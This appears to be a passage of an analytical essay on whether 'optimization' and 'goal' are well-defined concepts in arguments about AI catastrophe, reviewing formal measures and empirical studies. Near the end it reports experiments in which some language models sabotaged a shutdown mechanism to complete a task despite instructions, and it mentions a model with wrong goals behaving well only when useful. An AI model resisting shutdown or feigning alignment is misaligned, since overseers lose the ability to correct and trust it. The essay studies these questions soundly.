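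Counting outcomes assumes that they would all be equally likely without an optimizer. Yudkowsky also allowed for other baselines, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with the probability of doing at least this well by default. If the best of the 1,024 outcomes would have happened a quarter of the time anyway, it scores −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits instead of 10, though the outcome and the preferences are the same.

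So someone has to decide what would have happened by default. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and thought that finding the right default was basically the whole problem. Treating all outcomes as equally likely may be a poor default. *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* (Dingle and Hutter, 2026) argues that under certain circumstances the best solutions to a problem tend to be simple. If simple outcomes also turn up more often by chance, counting all outcomes equally overstates the bits of optimization needed to reach them.

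The measure also doesn't reflect how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4. An action that always produces the 3 scores log₂(3/2), or about 0.6 bits. An action that produces the 4 half the time and the 0 otherwise scores about 0.8 bits on average, though its average value is only 2.

Yudkowsky acknowledges some of these limits. He treats the number of bits as a measure of how surprised someone would be by the outcome if they thought no optimizer was present. He adds the condition that no better description makes talk of optimization unnecessary. If a coin always lands heads, we can say so without attributing a goal to it. He admits that nobody can calculate exact optimization power for the vast majority of real problems, though he thinks it still provides a standard to aim at.

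### A wide basin or an internal search

Flint's definition doesn't depend on anyone's surprise. He imagines builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint for a house. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. Flint calls something an optimizing system if it meets two conditions:

- From any state in a large set, the basin of attraction, it tends to move to a much smaller set of target states.
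- It still does so if someone disturbs it along the way.

A satellite fails the second condition, because it stays in a new orbit if you push it into one. A tree meets both conditions. It keeps growing toward its full size after someone cuts off a branch, though no one part of it optimizes the rest. For Flint, optimization is a matter of degree. A ball rolling into a valley stops if someone puts a barrier in its way, but a robot could lift the ball over. The ball and robot together are therefore a stronger optimizing system than the ball alone.

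Flint gives no rule for how small the target set must be, and its size depends on what we measure. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) argues that living systems can perform close to their physical limits while their parameters vary widely. The target set for such a system is small if we measure performance and large if we measure the parameters.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the definition of an optimizer that Ngo's essay quotes. The definition concerns only what happens inside a system. An optimizer searches through candidates a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, uses its stored objective to compute a score O(a) for each, and favours those with the highest scores. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer under this definition because its designer, not the cap, did the searching.

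Hubinger and colleagues care about search partly because a system that searches can produce behaviour completely new to the process that created it, as humans did when they built computers. They assume that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for this.

### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies the three definitions to familiar cases. Suppose the bowl's surface has 1,024 equal patches, and the ball comes to rest in the lowest one.

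| System | Yudkowsky: bits | Flint: convergence | Hubinger and colleagues: internal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | 10 if every patch is equally likely, 0 if the baseline includes gravity | Yes | No |
| Thermostat and house | 2 if the house would otherwise be at the right temperature a quarter of the time | Yes | No |
| Natural selection | Depends on whether the baseline is random molecules or random mutations | Sometimes | Yes by analogy, no if read strictly |
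| Network that labels photographs | 10 for picking the right label out of 1,024 equally likely ones | No | Generally no |
| Network that completes long projects | Many, if success is unlikely by default | Yes, if it recovers from setbacks | Unknown until someone looks inside |

Natural selection is the hardest case to classify. With the earlier invented fitness figures for sickle-cell disease, the sickle variant settles at 10% of gene copies from any starting share between 0 and 100%, and returns there after a disturbance, which meets Flint's definition. But if malaria disappears, the target changes, and over millions of years there may be no fixed target. Hubinger and colleagues describe evolution as an optimizer that selects for fitness, though they call this an analogy that would not survive intense scrutiny. Nothing in nature stores a formula for fitness, so evolution doesn't strictly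 fit their definition. *Optimization principles, revisited* (2026), which is about biology, finds it unclear what evolution implies about optimization.

The program that computes √2 can count as optimizing under all three definitions. It reaches a number that a random guess would almost never hit, and it searches for a low value of a function written in its code. If someone overwrites its current estimate while it runs, it still ends at √2. Training algorithms are similar, so calling training "optimization" is fairly safe. The definitions differ on trained networks, which are what the pessimists worry about.

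Flint's definition is the closest to what Soares means by "wanting", which is persistence despite obstacles. A pessimist could use it to describe a dangerous AI without making any claim about how the AI works internally. But thermostats also meet the definition, so the pessimist would still need to show that an advanced AI converges on its target despite human attempts to stop it, and that the target is bad for people.

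### A dial without a scale

One of the most recent attempts to formalize optimization is Dovetail's *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines an optimizer by how it changes the probabilities of states of the world. The definition uses an initial probability p(x) for each state x, a function g that gives each state a value, and a number k for optimizing power. When k is zero, the probabilities stay the same. As k rises, the average value of g never falls. As k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states close to the best available.

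In their main example, the new probability of each state is proportional to p(x) × e^(k × g(x)). They also describe an AI that controls two railway switches. If both trains turn, they crash. The AI agrees with people about the other three settings but wrongly gives the crash the highest value. Putting these values into the formula, with all four settings equally likely at first, gives:

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the AI | k = 0 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
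|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 26% | under 0.01% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 3.5% | under 0.01% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 | 25% | 70% | over 99.99% |

Cross and colleagues prove a general result about worlds with a finite number of states. Suppose people value some states more than others but consider none perfect. Suppose also that developers deploy an AI if its values match people's on all but a certain share of states. If that share allows even one mismatch, some set of values passes the check but leads to the worst outcome as k grows.

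This makes part of the pessimists' argument exact, but it proves only that such values exist. Concluding that training is likely to produce them would be the kind of inference that Belrose and Pope criticized.

The theorem also doesn't determine how large k is for a real AI, because k has no fixed scale. The definition allows an optimizer that goes straight to the best state as soon as k is above zero, so that optimizer is stronger at k = 0.1 than the one in the table is at k = 100. Even within the formula, doubling all the AI's values has the same effect as doubling k.

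### Measuring optimization in language models

Machine learning researchers already measure optimization for practical purposes. In a method called best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and a second program, the reward model, picks the one it scores highest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) measures the "degree of optimization" by how far this changes the probabilities of the model's answers. The measure is called KL distance, and the standard formula for it is

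KL distance = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,024, this gives 5.93 nats, or 8.6 bits. On Yudkowsky's measure, with the model's ordinary answers as the baseline, the same method scores about 10.8 bits on average if no two answers tie. The two measures stay about 2.3 bits apart for larger n, so people could convert one to the other by adding or subtracting that amount, as they do with Celsius and kelvin.

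The agreement does not hold outside this case. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats the standard formula only as an upper limit, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true distance can fall below it by any amount. For instance, if a model always gives the same answer, picking the best of 1,024 copies changes nothing, so the true distance is zero.

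Comparing different methods is harder still. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model to get higher scores, uses far more KL distance than best-of-n sampling. The paper concludes that KL distance is an inadequate measure of the quantity of optimization. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them by the reward model's score, but that score can't serve as a general unit because it depends on the reward model.

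KL distance is still useful. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers watch it closely during training because a very large value can reveal a bug or a broken model. Victor Regnault likewise found thermometers of one type that agreed with each other before anyone had an absolute scale.

### Why there may be no absolute scale

Thermometers are the most encouraging precedent for anyone trying to define optimization. Thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings, yet physicists eventually found an absolute scale. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* draws on another success, Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which turned the vague idea of information into a quantity measured in bits. In *Our research agenda*, Dovetail bets that mathematical tools will reveal properties that matter for safety, such as how strong an optimizer a system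 is.

But the makers of thermometers had two advantages. First, bodies left in contact come to the same temperature, whatever anyone believes or prefers, so the makers were all trying to measure the same thing. An observer who measures optimization in bits has to choose a ranking of outcomes and a baseline, and two careful observers can choose differently without either making an error. Definitions of optimization also differ on whether the ball in the bowl is optimizing at all. Second, Kelvin could build his scale on Carnot's limit, which depends only on temperature. Nobody has shown that anything important about an AI depends only on its amount of optimization, regardless of the kind of system.

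The definitions of optimization don't coincide the way Church's and Turing's definitions of computability did. They seem to describe different properties: how unlikely a result was, how well a system recovers from interference, and how it chooses what to do. Someone might still find a deeper theory that connects them.

People use "optimization" both for a phenomenon and for a proposed cause. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes trained agents that exploited a bug in a simulated world to "surf" on boxes, and attributes such behaviour to "optimization pressure". We could instead say that training kept whatever scored well, without losing any meaning. *Take Goodhart Seriously* makes a riskier claim. It suggests that optimization pressure, acting on neural networks' tendency to learn simple solutions, leads to long-horizon planning. Because this claim is about a cause, it needs evidence about how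 planning develops in networks.

The argument for catastrophe also applies the word "optimization" far beyond the cases where anyone has measured it. Researchers can compare a language model's answers before and after training, but nobody can list every possible state of the world and how probable each would be without the AI. Carissimo and Korecki discuss the limits of optimization in complex, open social systems, and criticize the belief among engineers that a more powerful method would overcome them. An AI acting in the world would face such limits too, though they might not be enough to protect people from it.

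The most likely outcome for "optimization" is revision, with the word splitting into several exact concepts, as "heat" did. Dovetail has already started this work. *Order-theoretic optimization* counts a system as optimizing if its state moves up some ordering, and acknowledges that comparing how strongly two systems optimize usually requires more structure than the ordering. Dovetail's *Optimization* lists several separate measures of strength, including bits, bits per unit of time, robustness to disturbance, and how easily someone could redirect the system to a new target.

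If "optimization" does split into robustness and search, a pessimist about AI will have to say which concept each step of the argument uses. The claim that an AI will resist correction is about robustness, while the claim that it will find plans nobody expected is more plausibly about search. Evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other. A ball returns to the bottom of a bowl without searching for anything, and a chess program searches millions of positions but does nothing to stop someone from unplugging it.

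## Where "goal" falls

In the 1940s, von Neumann and Morgenstern gave an exact account of something like a goal. Their theorem turns a consistent set of choices into a utility function. Suppose someone prefers a holiday to a bicycle and a bicycle to nothing, and we assign the holiday a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. If they like the bicycle and a 60% chance of the holiday equally, the bicycle's utility is 0.6. An even chance of the bicycle or the holiday is then worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, so they should choose it over a 75% chance of the holiday.

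### What the coherence theorems prove

The method works for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two options, they prefer one or are exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if they like X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, they like X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if they prefer X to Y, they also prefer a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the rest of the gamble is the same.
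- Continuity: if they prefer X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

Pessimists usually argue that advanced AI will meet such conditions because a system that violates them loses things it values. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink they started with, three pence poorer. Such arguments are called money pumps, and people in AI safety often say that "coherence theorems" prove the general case.

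In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley (EJT online) checked the theorems people cite and found that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns which preferences a utility function can represent, not losses. Money-pump arguments do concern losses, but they depend on extra assumptions.

Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you choose it, but it probably wouldn't. You have what he calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent it. This might seem to leave you open to a money pump. You swap the egg for the album, then the album for the same egg with a chip in it. You had no preference between the options in either swap, yet you end up with something worse than you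 started with.

You can escape by never choosing an option you consider worse than one you turned down earlier. If you gave up the perfect egg, you refuse the chipped one. Thornley shows that this rule protects against every money pump for completeness and never makes you act against your preferences, provided that your strict preferences are transitive and you can foresee the trades. The best recent money pumps for the other three conditions assume completeness, so they don't work against you either. A system that follows the rule may come to look more like a utility maximizer over time, because each option it turns down limits what it will accept later. But that is a much weaker claim than the theorems were supposed to prove.

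Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, had made a different objection, which applies even to systems with complete preferences. He argued that maximizing a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed, since even a rock maximizes one. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this. Money pumps don't answer the objection, because a utility function can rank whole histories instead of final results. If the tea drinker enjoys the swapping, for example, they have spent three pence on something they wanted, so they haven't lost anything.

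Defenders can answer that training would remove such tastes, because an AI that runs in circles will do badly if developers score it on its results. This seems right, but it relies on a fact about how developers train AI systems, which researchers have to establish by studying training.

### An agent or a device

To get around Shah's objection, a measure of goals has to let some behaviour count against a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, found a way to do this by turning Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. An observer watches a triangle move around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. One hypothesis is that the triangle is a device, which reacts by rule to whatever is in front of it and to its own last move. The other is that it is an agent, which is heading for one of the balloons and usually takes a best available step. The observer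 gives each hypothesis a probability of one half at first, then applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) ÷ (P(path | agent) + P(path | device))

The table gives −ln P(path) under each hypothesis. Lower is better, and each extra point makes the path about 2.7 times less probable.

| What the triangle does | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
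| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

For the straight path, the difference of about 6.9 points gives odds of roughly 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The device has more than 10¹⁴ possible sets of rules, while the agent has only four possible goals, so a goal that fits the path has a large advantage.

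The limit of four goals, which the observer chose, also prevents everything from counting as an agent. If the triangle had headed purposefully for an empty corner, no hypothesis about balloons would have fitted. The fifth row depends on another choice. The figure of 30.3 is for a triangle that can change goals. If the observer assumes that agents keep one goal, the figure becomes 92.1, and the triangle looks like a device.

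### Would it act differently in a different world?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might look perfectly suited to stopping the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

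In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time. The mouse goes the way it intends 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it tries to go left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time. The two chances swap. A mouse that learns about the change and starts going left passes the test, but one that keeps going right out of habit doesn't.

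A thermostat fails this test because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if someone altered the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process counts as an agent, but the trained system generally doesn't, because its behaviour is fixed once training ends and would change only if someone retrained it.

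That result is awkward for the pessimists, because they worry about what a system does after training. It may not apply to language models, though. Their parameters are usually fixed too, but a model that reads that a command now deletes files instead of copying them can stop using it. People can test whether it does so reliably.

### A score for goals

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better you can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has a particular goal. Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between two options and picks the better one 90% of the time:

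1. Someone who assumes nothing gives each option a probability of 1/2. Their average surprise is −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit per choice.
2. Someone who assumes that the system wants the better option, but makes mistakes, gives each option a weight of e^(βU). Here U is its utility, +1 for the better option and −1 for the worse, and β is a number that represents how reliable the system is. Setting β to ln 3 gives weights of 3 and 1/3, so the better option has a probability of 3 ÷ (3 + 1/3) = 0.9.
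3. Their average surprise is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.47 bits.
4. Assuming the goal therefore saves 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits per choice.

A system that always picked the better option would score 1 bit, and one that picked at random would score 0. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that heads for cheese 80% of the time, which scores 0.28 bits (0.19 in the natural units they use). A goal that the system's choices can't affect always scores zero. For example, assuming that the mouse is trying to make it rain tomorrow doesn't help predict whether it will go left or right.

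The measure has some good properties. Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, because β adjusts, whereas the parameter k in Cross and colleagues' definition of an optimizer has no fixed scale. The score also drops when a task gets easier, since success is then weaker evidence that the system was trying. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect next week only through tomorrow, it must be at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward next week's. This is a small but exact result about instrumental goals, and it falls well short of proving that the system will seek power.

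The score depends heavily on what the observer chooses to measure. Anything that behaves predictably has the highest possible score for the goal of producing its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would tell us little. A system might also score low while steering strongly toward something nobody thought to measure. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a low score doesn't show that a system has no goals.

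### Whether goals depend on the observer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that this dependence is unavoidable. They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these depends on the observer's choices. Someone studying a person with a stick can draw the boundary around the person alone or include the stick. Any behavior fits some goal, so observers need a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful. The title of another paper, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), expresses a similar view.

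Abel and colleagues say their argument is philosophical, not a formal proof. Even if they are right, the consequences may be mild. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and physicists still reason about it exactly. But physicists have rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has such rules for goals. Abel and colleagues do suggest choosing between frames by how well each helps people predict or explain behaviour. By that standard the choice isn't arbitrary, and someone who attributes a useless goal to a rock is using a bad frame.

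The formal accounts still disagree about simple cases:

| System | Agent or device? | Would it adapt? | Predictive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock that happens to block a pipe | Perhaps an agent | No | Zero, because it has only one option |
| Thermostat | Borderline | Only together with its designers | High for the room's temperature |
| Trained network that plays Go | Agent | Generally only together with its training | High for winning |

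"Goal" doesn't pass the test that "computable function" passed in 1936, when independent definitions turned out to describe the same functions. Two of the columns concern how well a goal predicts behaviour in observed conditions, and the middle one concerns what happens when conditions change, but a system may have one property without the other.

### What language models seem to want

The best-known evidence that current systems have something like a utility function comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 language models to choose the outcome they preferred from a pair, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would be counted as indifferent.

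Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the answers by giving each outcome an average utility and a variance. If two averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the higher one about 84% of the time. They also counted preferences that run in a circle. Three comparisons between three outcomes can turn out in eight ways, two of them circular, so a model that answered at random would produce circles 25% of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time. Larger models also gave firmer answers. They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

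The answers are consistent, but that may not be evidence of wanting. A model that had learned the populations of 500 cities would also give almost no circular answers about which of two cities is bigger, but this wouldn't show that it wanted cities to grow. A model might also have learned how good or bad people consider various outcomes, and give those ratings when asked for its own preferences. To show that the ranking is a goal, researchers need to see the model act on it without being asked.

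The form of the question matters too. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the preferences models express in survey-style tests often change with the format. A forced choice between "A" and "B" also has no option for indifference, although Mazeika and colleagues treat answers that vary with the order of the options as a sign of indifference.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) tests how fully models use their abilities when given a goal, in order to separate not trying from not being able. It measures each model's skill at parts of a task, predicts how well the model could do on the whole task if it used those skills fully, and compares that prediction with its actual score. If random choices would score 10 points, the model's skills would allow 50, and it scores 40, then it has used (40 − 10)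 ÷ (50 − 10) = 75% of its ability. Most of the models fell short of full use. The results were fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something about the model and not just the task. Prompts urging the models to try harder made only a moderate difference.

When models have to choose their own goals, they don't behave much like people. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave five models a learning task from cognitive science in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most models either kept exploiting a single solution or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model varied little. Molinaro and colleagues note that their findings still need confirmation outside the laboratory.

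### A hot mess

If an advanced AI pursues the wrong goal, its mistakes should point in a consistent direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., 2026) tests whether they do by running models repeatedly on the same tasks and splitting their errors into bias, which is the same each time, and variance, which changes between attempts. It calls variance's share of the error "incoherence". Suppose a model's answers are 3 too high on average, with a variance of 1. Its average squared error is 3² + 1 = 10, and its incoherence is 1/10, or 10%. A model that was right on average, with a variance of 10, would have the same average squared error but an incoherence of 100%.

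In the tasks studied, the longer models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of size was mixed, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. This is evidence against one version of the pessimists' view, in which more capable systems converge on a fixed target and systematically miss what people want.

The result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. If a better model cuts the bias in the example from 3 to 1 and the variance from 1 to 0.5, its squared error falls from 10 to 1.5, but its incoherence rises from 10% to 33%, even though it has become more accurate and more reliable. The result doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can rank outcomes consistently when it answers with a single letter and still act inconsistently over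 a long task.

One forecast about goals did come before the evidence. Pessimists had long predicted, based on instrumental convergence, that capable systems would resist being shut down. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter et al., 2025) reported that several models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task, even when told not to interfere with it. But Rajamanoharan and Nanda, at Google DeepMind, examined an earlier version of the experiment and found that the models stopped resisting once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task.

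"It is trying to finish the task" predicts the first result better than "It wants to survive" predicts the second, though still only fairly well. So a goal helped people predict behaviour here, but the users had supplied that goal and could partly override it, as Christiano said of language models in his reply to Soares. People who investigated incidents involving AI agents in 2026 also explained the agents' behaviour partly by what the agents seemed to be aiming at. Explanations given afterwards are weak evidence by themselves that goals predict behaviour, but investigators could test them by changing what the agents stood to gain and seeing whether they behaved differently.

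### Summaries, causes and stable targets

"Goal" can mean a summary of how a system behaves, an internal cause of that behaviour, or a target the system would keep pursuing far outside its training conditions. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

"Goal" works well as a summary of behavior. Saying that a chess program is trying to win, or that a coding agent is trying to make its tests pass, helps people predict what it will do. MacDermott and colleagues have shown that this improvement in prediction can be measured in bits, at least in small artificial worlds. Used this way, "goal" is close to a phenomenon concept like fire, and it would still be useful after almost any discovery about what happens inside the machine. Dennett defended this use, and reductionists such as Belrose and Pope can mostly accept it.

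Some evidence, mainly from simple systems, suggests that goals can be internal causes of behavior. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini et al., 2023) examined a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. It identified eleven channels that tracked the cheese's position, and showed that altering those channels could partly redirect the network to other places. This is hard to explain if the goal is only an observer's interpretation. But the network had several goals, which depended on the situation, and it stored the cheese's position redundantly in many places.

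Researchers are now looking for something similar in language models. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) intervenes on a model and checks whether what it writes afterwards agrees with a chosen sub-goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour in altered environments with probes of the model's internal representations. It reasonably argues for doing both because a system with the wrong goals might behave well whenever that was useful to it. However, a sub-goal that lasts for one task is much more limited than the lasting aims that worry the pessimists.

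The combination also lets researchers apply the most promising test from the history of science, agreement between independent measurements. If a behavioural score, a causal test and an internal probe all identified the same goal in the same large model, that would be evidence of the kind Perrin gathered for atoms, provided the methods didn't share a fault. At present, researchers have mostly used these methods separately, on different systems, and have no common scale for the results.

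The argument for catastrophe depends most on stable targets, which have the least support. In the older coin experiment, the intended goal fitted the system's behaviour only until the conditions changed. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure could mislead people in the same way, because it covers only observed conditions. They suggest that researchers might tell true goals from spurious ones by changing those conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do. That would help, but experimenters can only make changes that are possible now, and a far more powerful system would have options it never had in any test.

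Soares argues that long projects require persistence, which gives some reason to expect AI systems to have more stable targets as they improve. But this argument supports stability only over the length of a project, and in conditions similar to those in which the system learned to complete projects. It doesn't show that the target would last beyond that, and *The Hot Mess of AI* gives some reason to doubt stability even within long tasks.

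"Goal" therefore looks more like "gene" than "phlogiston". The word will probably survive but split into several concepts, some of which researchers can already measure. But geneticists could rely on the gene map because it described how flies inherit traits in the crosses they were making. A pessimist who infers from "this system behaves as though it has a goal" that "a far more capable system would hold on to its goal against all of us" extends the concept as Kelvin extended measurements from the top kilometre of rock to the whole Earth.
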